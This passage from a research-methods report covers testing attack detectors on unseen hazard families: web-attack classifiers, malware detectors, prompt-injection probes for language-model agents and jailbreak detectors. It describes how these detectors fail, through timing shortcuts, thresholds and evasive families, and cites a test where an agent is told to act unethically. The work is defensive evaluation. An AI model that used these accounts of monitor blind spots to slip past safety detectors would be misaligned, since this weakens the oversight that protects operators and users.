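By recall alone, the retrained ModernBERT ties with Jev and beats Qwen. But it also flagged 89% of the twins, so it would have flagged most of these requests whatever the parameter contained. Retraining on the older exploits raised its recall by 33 points but raised its false alarm rate on the twins by 88 points.

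The difference between the two rates still doesn't measure recognition by itself, because it depends on the threshold. Jev flagged 37% of the twins, but it scored every exploit higher than its own twin. It did respond to the attack, but a threshold suited to browsing traffic was too low for requests that look like a scanner's. The hand-written rule set had a larger difference, 73 points, but ranked the pairs less well, with an AUROC of 0.895 against Jev's 1.000. An operator protecting an application that receives many unusual requests would need both the difference and the AUROC.

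Some attacks have no twin. In a file upload or an authentication bypass, the whole request may be the attack, so replacing the harmful part leaves nothing to compare. The twin results don't measure how the detectors handle these attacks.

### Injections that arrive on schedule

Even the timing of an attack can become a shortcut. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested probes on six open language models acting as agents in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The usual evaluation compares the moments just after an agent has read an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. These moments also differ in timing and text length, because injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the text longer.

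To measure how much this reveals, the researchers trained a classifier on only seven numbers, such as the count of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output, without the wording or the language model's activations. Its AUROC was still between 0.96 and 0.98, close to the probes' scores. On applications withheld entirely from training, the classifier still scored 0.91 to 0.96. Injections followed a similar schedule in all the applications.

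Each attack's clean twin was the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. The probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 when they had to separate attacks from these twins. The probes had learned something about injections, since the seven numbers alone scored only 0.65 to 0.75 on this comparison. But at the default threshold, the probes also flagged most of the clean twins.

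Kale and Vishwanath then trained new probes with the clean twins and harmless look-alikes as matched negatives. A look-alike is an innocent notice formatted like an attack. They also added some attacks without formatting, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The table gives the median percentage flagged at the default threshold.

| Test item | Usual training, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Usual training, withheld applications | Matched training, withheld applications |
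|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Look-alikes | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instructions to a human reader | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attacks in plain text | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

On familiar applications, the new probes gave far fewer false alarms than the earlier ones and caught almost as many attacks. Their AUROC for separating attacks from twins rose to 0.98, though nearly half of that improvement came from a change of classifier. On withheld applications, the new probes missed many more plain-text attacks. Their AUROC for separating those attacks from twins still rose from 0.78 to 0.85, so much of the loss came from lower scores for attacks and twins alike.

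Matched training mainly removes the shortcuts that the researchers thought of. All the look-alikes in training used one attack template. When the researchers put harmless notices in two other templates, the new probes flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% in the training template.

A shortcut also does less damage at a strict threshold. When the researchers set thresholds so that each probe flagged 1% of a withheld application's normal tool outputs, the usual probes caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the new ones caught 74%. The tester should compare twins at the threshold the operator will use, because the default threshold can exaggerate the problem.

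### When a low score is misleading

A model can also recognise a hazard and still get a low held-out score, because the best threshold can shift between datasets. In Fomin's data, the threshold with the best F1 varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between withheld datasets. On one called deepset, where 37% of prompts are malicious, F1 was about eight points higher at 0.01 than at the default of 0.5. The probe had scored many attacks low, but still higher than most harmless prompts.

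On another dataset, BIPIA, the probe also scored best at a threshold of 0.01, with a gain of 17 points, but for a different reason. About 95% of BIPIA's items are malicious, so flagging everything gives an F1 of $2 \times 0.953 / 1.953$, or 0.98. The probe's AUROC was only 0.655, which means it ranked the items badly, and no threshold would have fixed that.

Pooling scores across folds can lower an AUROC in a similar way. A dataset with only malicious or only benign items has no AUROC, so Fomin pooled the scores from all folds. Scores from separately fitted probes are not on a common scale, and this mismatch could explain part of the fall from 0.996 to 0.912.

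Untidy text can also make a detector miss threats it recognises in their usual form. When David and colleagues added ordinary typing errors to prompts, recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, although AUROC fell by less than a point. The language models still interpreted the writer's request correctly in about 95% of cases. The probe read the activations at the last position of the message, close to some of the errors. When the researchers retrained it on activations from a few words later, nearly all the loss disappeared.

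Unusual harmless data have the same effect. On web requests from the 2007 contest, Kisielewicz and colleagues found that Jev flagged only 10% of LDAP injections, which are attacks on the directories where organisations keep user accounts. The contest's synthetic harmless requests contain a lot of attack-like noise, and Jev gave the typical one a 0.80 probability of being an attack, compared with 0.07 for real browsing. To be flagged, an attack had to score higher than 95% of these synthetic requests. The n-gram model caught 99% of the same attacks, so a tester with only this dataset would have concluded that the cruder detector was much better at recognising attacks.

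Wrong labels can give even a perfect detector a low score. The researchers rejected one public collection of web traffic because most of it came from a single client that had run a vulnerability scan. Of that client's requests labelled normal, 46.1% carried an attack payload. Suppose a detector scores every attack above every harmless request, and the tester sets its threshold to flag 5% of these "normal" requests. All the flagged requests are then attacks, but they are only 5 / 46.1, or about 11%, of the mislabelled attacks. If correctly labelled attacks score similarly, the detector's measured recall is also about 11%.

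The test attacks may be broken. In an early version of their exploit test, Kisielewicz and colleagues counted some plain page requests as attacks and replaced parts of some payloads with random text. Jev flagged 88% of the exploits in that version and 98% after the researchers corrected these errors.

### Testing in pairs

A tester can check for both mistakes by giving each withheld attack a twin. For $n$ pairs of an attack $x_k$ and its twin $x'_k$, a detector with scores $s$ and threshold $t$ has a net detection rate $N$ and a ranking rate $P$:

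$$N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s(x_k)>t]-\mathbf{1}[s(x'_k)>t]\Big), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s(x_k)>s(x'_k)]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and a tie in the ranking counts as half.

1. **Write the twins** before running the detector. Replace only the harmful part, and keep the format, encoding and approximate length. The twin of a fake password-reset email, for instance, could have the same text with a link to the company's real site.
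2. **Add look-alikes**, with harmless content in the attack's own formatting.
3. **Check the labels.** Have someone read a sample of each kind and confirm that the attacks would do harm and that the twins and look-alikes would not.
4. **Keep the pairs out of training.** If the detector trains on twins or look-alikes, write separate ones for the test.
5. **Run a blind control** on the attacks and ordinary benign items, using everything except the part that carries the harm. If it beats chance, repair the data before going on.
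6. **Set the threshold** on ordinary benign traffic, at the false-positive rate the operator can accept, and report recall, $N$ and $P$ together. If $N$ is low but $P$ is high, the detector responds to the harmful part and the threshold is wrong for these items. If $P$ is near 0.5, the detector isn't responding to the harmful part, however high its recall.
7. **List the attacks that have no twin** and report recall on them separately.

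## What does a result say about a hazard nobody has met yet?

A developer who withholds one family and tests on ten thousand of its attacks learns a lot about that family, but gets only one example of how the system handles a family it wasn't trained on. A new hazard will be a family of its own, so the developer learns more about how the system would handle it by testing more withheld families, and hardly anything by testing more attacks from each.

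Statisticians have the same problem whenever data come in groups. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives the example of a study that samples classrooms in a city and then several children in each. Children in one classroom tend to resemble each other, so a large sample from a few classrooms is weak evidence about a child in a classroom outside the sample.

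### Items, training runs and families

A held-out score can vary for three reasons, and adding data that reduces one source of variation doesn't reduce the other two. The table gives rough estimates of how much each source changes ModernBERT's recall at a 5% false-positive rate, calculated from the results of Kisielewicz and colleagues.

| Source of variation | Where it appears | Standard deviation (points) |
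|---|---|---|
| Test items | The recall of one run on 2,858 withheld path traversal attacks | 0.9 |
| Training runs | Ten runs without path traversal, which differ only by chance | 11 |
| Families | Average recall on seven families, each withheld in turn | 16 |

The first figure is too low, because many of the attacks are variants of the same payloads. The third includes some variation between runs. Even so, an error bar based on test items alone would be about ±2 points, while the next family could easily score 30 points lower.

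Suppose a tester averages the held-out scores of $k$ families, with $S$ training runs and $n$ test items for each. The variance of that average is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar H) \approx \frac{\sigma_F^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{kS} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{kn}$$

where $\sigma_F^2$, $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_I^2$ are the variances between families, runs and items. Ten times as many attacks per family shrink only the last term, which is already tiny. And even a tester who knew the average exactly could not say how far from it the next family would fall.

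### What a perfect record is worth

Suppose a tester sets a pass mark, such as 90% recall at a 5% false-positive rate, and a system passes on all $k$ withheld families. Let $q$ be the share of all families, including future ones, on which it would fail. If the tested families are independent draws from that population, the chance of passing every time is $(1-q)^k$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ that makes this chance 5%:

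$$(1-q)^k = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Families tested, all passed | 95% upper bound on the share of families failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A system that fails on a third of all families could therefore still pass seven out of seven. Jev passed all seven in the web-attack study, but the 35% upper bound on its failure rate would apply only if those families were new to it, which nobody outside TypeSafe can check. ModernBERT misses the 90% mark on two of the seven, path traversal and Log4Shell, which raises the upper bound to 66%.

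No study of attack detectors or guard models described so far withheld anywhere near 59 families. Splitting the existing families more finely would raise the count but not help, because the formula needs independent draws and the pieces would be closely related. Even the seven web families are not fully independent, since some share a mechanism or an encoding quirk. If the seven amount to only three independent cases, the bound is 63%.

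### Whether known families are a fair sample

The calculation also assumes that future hazards come from the same population as the tested families. This is doubtful because testers can only withhold a family if someone has noticed it, named it and collected enough examples, and each of those steps favours some families over others.

Malware collections show how many threat families a minimum sample size can exclude from testing. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) covers 3.2 million malicious and harmless files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024. Its training and test sets include 6,787 identified malware families, but only 2,538 have ten or more files. Twelve families supplied 34% of the malicious files, and another 16% had no family label. A tester who needs at least ten files per family would have to leave out 63% of the named families. New families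 are likely to be among those left out because they start small.

Adversaries also select some of the hazards a model meets, since an attacker who can choose between two methods has good reason to use the one that defences miss. Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products had flagged at first, though at least five unrelated products flagged each of them later. A classifier trained on a year of other files had an AUROC of 0.997 on ordinary files from the following 12 weeks and 0.954 on this evasive set, so it ranked a malicious file below a harmless one about 15 times as often on the evasive set. Some of the evasive files dated from the classifier's training period, which should have made them easier. The files were chosen because antivirus products had missed them, and the classifier also did worse on them, so different defences seem to share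 some blind spots.

A simple model shows how much this kind of selection can matter. Suppose a system fails on a share $q$ of families, and attackers are $w$ times as likely to use a family it fails on as one it catches. The share of new hazards that it fails on is then

$$q' = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

With $q = 0.05$ and $w = 10$, $q'$ is 34%. A developer who had passed 59 families, and so had a bound of 5%, would then be about as uncertain as one who had passed only seven. Nobody knows $w$ for any real system, and it probably rises as attackers learn which defence they face.

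New technology can change the population of hazards. Dorn and colleagues give the example of indirect prompt injection, which no sample of hazards from before models used tools could have included. No adversary chooses accidental hazards, but they can still come from parts of a new system that are newer than the list of families.

### The reply that new hazards are made of old parts

Some researchers would argue that few hazards are entirely new. A new attack usually combines familiar mechanisms, so a system that recognises the mechanisms should recognise the combination. If that is right, tests should sample mechanisms rather than named families, and the known families may cover those mechanisms quite well.

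*AsmRAG* (2026) offers some support. It describes a malware detector that looks up known programs whose code does similar things, instead of comparing the general features of files. Over four successive periods from June 2023 to December 2024, the detector's F1 score fell 1.7 points, from 0.968 to 0.951, while the scores of two detectors that rely on file features or on images of files fell 4.3 and 3.4 points. The paper attributes the smaller drop to new variants sharing malicious logic with old samples even when their surface changes. The results fit that explanation, but the periods sort files by date, so they don't show how the detector did on new families. A better detector might also decline more slowly for some other reason.

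The collection by Joyce and colleagues allows a more direct test. It contains 75 families that each have at least ten files in the last 12 weeks and none in the training year, 2,709 files in total. The researchers measured the area under the classifier's precision-recall curve, which summarises how often its flags are right as it catches more of the malware. The area was 0.899 for these families and more than 0.99 for all malware in the same weeks. They conclude that the classifier handles new versions of old families well and new families less well.

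Part of that fall occurs because this measure drops when malicious files are rarer. The test of new families had 112 harmless files for every malicious one, while the full test had equal numbers. The evasive files, which defences had missed, are a fairer comparison. The classifier scored only 0.572 on them, although that test had just 48 harmless files for every malicious one. So most new families apparently shared something useful with old ones. The evasive files were much harder, which suggests that old parts are a poor guide in exactly the cases an attacker would choose.

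Better evidence would need a list of mechanisms fixed in advance. Each time a new hazard appeared, people who had not seen the detector's results would record which listed mechanisms the hazard used and whether any part of it was not on the list. If the reply is right, few hazards would have much that was not on the list, and detectors would catch hazards with familiar parts about equally well regardless of when they appeared. A tester could then remove one mechanism from training by dropping it from every family that uses it, and retrain the detector. If recall on new hazards with that mechanism did not fall, the detector was relying on something else. Even familiar parts do not guarantee detection, as authentication bypasses made up of ordinary requests show.

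### A 5% guarantee that let through 65%

Some systems come with a mathematical guarantee, and it is tempting to think that this also covers new hazards. The 5% rule that Kisielewicz and colleagues tried comes from conformal prediction, a set of methods that turn a model's scores into decisions with a limited error rate. The rule sorts each web request into one of three groups. It closes the request as harmless, raises an alert or sends it to a reviewer. For each withheld family, it works like this:

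1. **Score known attacks.** The detector scores a set of calibration attacks from the other six families.
2. **Set the attack threshold.** With $n$ calibration attacks and a permitted error of $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold $t_{\text{low}}$ is the $k$-th lowest of their scores, where $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$. For 999 attacks, it is the 50th lowest.
3. **Set the harmless threshold.** The second threshold, $t_{\text{high}}$, is the score that about 1% of harmless calibration requests exceed.
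4. **Decide what each request could be.** It could be an attack if its score is at least $t_{\text{low}}$, and it could be harmless if its score is at most $t_{\text{high}}$.
5. **Act.** The rule closes the request if it could only be harmless and raises an alert if it could only be an attack. If both or neither are possible, a reviewer gets it.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If a new attack is exchangeable with the 999 calibration attacks, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, ties aside. The rule can close it only if its score is below the 50th lowest calibration score, which means it ranks among the lowest 50. The chance of that is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

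With ModernBERT, the rule met its guarantee on known families but dismissed 65% of withheld path traversal attacks, 43% of Log4Shell and 11% of SQL injection. For each of the other four families, it dismissed 5% or less. On a site with ten million requests a day, of which 10,000 are path traversal attacks, the guarantee would seem to allow about 500 dismissed attacks, but at the measured rate the rule would dismiss about 6,500.

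The proof is valid, but its guarantee doesn't cover the withheld path traversal attacks because they are not exchangeable with the calibration attacks. ModernBERT's strong performance on known attacks made this gap harder to see. It separated them from harmless traffic so well that $t_{\text{high}}$ was lower than $t_{\text{low}}$, and the rule then closed every request scoring no higher than $t_{\text{high}}$. In effect, the harmless traffic alone determined which attacks were dismissed, and nearly two-thirds of the traversal attacks scored no higher than the 99th percentile of that traffic.

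The rule also treats the attack as the unit of evidence. Lee and colleagues prove a version for groups, which gives every calibration group the same total weight, regardless of its size, and reserves an equal share for the new group. The formula assumes the worst case for that reserved share. With $K$ calibration groups the share is $1/(K+1)$, so guaranteeing that a rule dismisses at most 5% of attacks from a new family requires at least 19 families for calibration, in addition to those used for training. With six, the reserved share is 14%, and the rule could meet the 5% limit only by never closing anything.

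This promise is an average over families, so it would allow a rule that dismissed every attack from one family in twenty. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, offer a guarantee that covers most of the items in a new group at once. One of their methods is close to a leave-one-family-out test. For each group left out, it finds the margin of error that would cover, say, 95% of the items. It then takes one of the largest margins as the allowance for a new group. With $m$ groups and a confidence of $1-\delta$, that is the margin in place

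$$\lceil (1-\delta)(m+1) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest. Seven groups have no eighth margin, so the confidence cannot exceed 7/8, or 87.5%.

That is a useful guarantee to get from seven groups, but Duchi and colleagues found that their intervals could be wider than necessary. A detector's allowance would have to suit its worst family, and ModernBERT would have to flag far more than 5% of harmless traffic to catch 95% of path traversal. The remedy Duchi and colleagues propose uses a little information from the new group, and *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) likewise covers groups that already have a few observations. Such methods could help in the first days after a hazard appears, but not before, when there is nothing to observe. All of these guarantees also assume that the new group is exchangeable with the old ones, which is not true when an attacker picks a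 family because the detector misses it.

### If a known family is never a true unknown

A critic could say that the test is misconceived because somebody knew about every withheld family when it was designed. Developers chose their detector's input format and features with such attacks in mind, related families stayed in training, and a pretrained model may have been trained on text about the withheld family. Success under those conditions is weak evidence of how a model would handle a hazard that nobody had in mind.

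The objection is sound when a detector passes the test. It is much weaker when a detector fails, because most of these advantages make the test easier. ModernBERT missed almost half of the withheld path traversal attacks, even though they are among the oldest and best documented attacks on websites. An operator who believed the detector would catch any web attack now knows that it doesn't, without assuming anything about how future hazards arise. The failure also gives the developer something to work on, such as the detector's tendency to classify unfamiliar strings as harmless.

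Bad labels or an unsuitable threshold can produce a false failure, and even a real failure doesn't show that failures are common. If a system fails on one of seven families, the 95% lower bound on the share of families it would fail on is $1 - 0.95^{1/7}$, or 0.7%. This bound depends on the same sampling assumption as the upper bound.

### Other tests and the claims they support

Developers can make up for some of these weaknesses by adding tests of other kinds, each of which supports a different claim.

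| Test | Claim that a good result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding known families | The system copes with some known kinds of hazard that its training lacked | Future families may differ from those collected |
| Splitting data by date | It would have coped with what came in the following months | Most later items may be versions of old families |
| Testing on hazards as they appear | It copes with the new hazards that people are finding now | Cases are few, and undetected hazards are missing |
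| Inventing new families | It copes with hazards that no training data describe | The inventors can only test what they can imagine |
| Measuring abstention | It passes unfamiliar inputs to a reviewer | Harmless but unusual inputs use up the reviewer's time |

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) made **splits by date** prominent in malware research. The researchers argued that two mistakes commonly inflated results for Android malware detectors, whose published F1 scores of up to 0.99 made the problem look nearly solved: testers let detectors train on apps newer than those in the test, and they used unrealistic proportions of malware. The researchers re-examined three detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years, under rules that prevented both mistakes. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even detectors that developers keep retraining may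 not perform consistently over time.

The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) requires a split by date for any claim about future performance. It adds that a single snapshot cannot show change over time, however the tester divides it. One split by date is still not enough. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) notes that a tester can happen to pick a favorable date, and that old malware often re-emerges, so a later file may not be a new hazard. The paper recommends repeating the test with a window that moves through the data.

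A fall in the score after the split date also has two possible causes, new families and change within known ones. *AndroTruth* (2025) reports scores well below those from random splits when models were trained on earlier Android malware and tested on later samples of the same families. The 75 new families in the collection by Joyce and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because they are later than the training data and absent from it. Where a collection has dates and family labels, testers should report scores on such families separately.

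**Tests on hazards as they appear** come closest to measuring what developers want to know, but they are slow. All nine web exploits published after Jev's release belonged to known classes, so they add little to the count of new families. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed ten months of jailbreak attempts from 2023, partly from user votes on a website that collected them. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut the share it missed from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

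This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. Piet and colleagues say that it fails when an attack is completely new, so they built a separate monitor that tests a prompt's effects. The monitor combines the suspicious part of a prompt with questions already known to be harmful and checks whether the language model answers them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%. But the monitor caught some kinds of attack that the retrained detector had missed. It doesn't need earlier examples of an attack, but it does need examples of harm. The study assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector.

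Newly invented families avoid the problem of earlier exposure, at least until someone publishes them. Dorn and colleagues proposed building such tests for kinds of system that have no safeguards yet. Each test would include a small working application, records of normal and abnormal behaviour, and a simple safeguard to show that detection is possible. In their first test, they told an AI agent to act ethically in half of its text-adventure games and unethically in the other half, then hid those instructions from the detector. The setting is new, but the misconduct, such as lying and physical harm, is familiar. A team that invents hazards should therefore include people who did not build the system, and record which known mechanisms each invention uses.

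A system that can abstain aims to notice that an input is unfamiliar rather than to recognise a new hazard. The conformal rule abstains when a score falls between its two thresholds and neither label fits. With ModernBERT, it sent 57% of withheld cross-site scripting to a reviewer for that reason, while sending or flagging less than 1% of harmless traffic. Kisielewicz and colleagues also asked the zero-shot decision models four versions of the same question and treated disagreement between the answers as uncertainty. For all but one of the models, the answers disagreed less on withheld attacks than on harmless requests. An escalation rule that added disagreement to confidence caught fewer attacks than confidence alone when both escalated the same amount of harmless traffic. A developer who relies on abstention therefore still has to withhold families to find out whether the system abstains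 on them.
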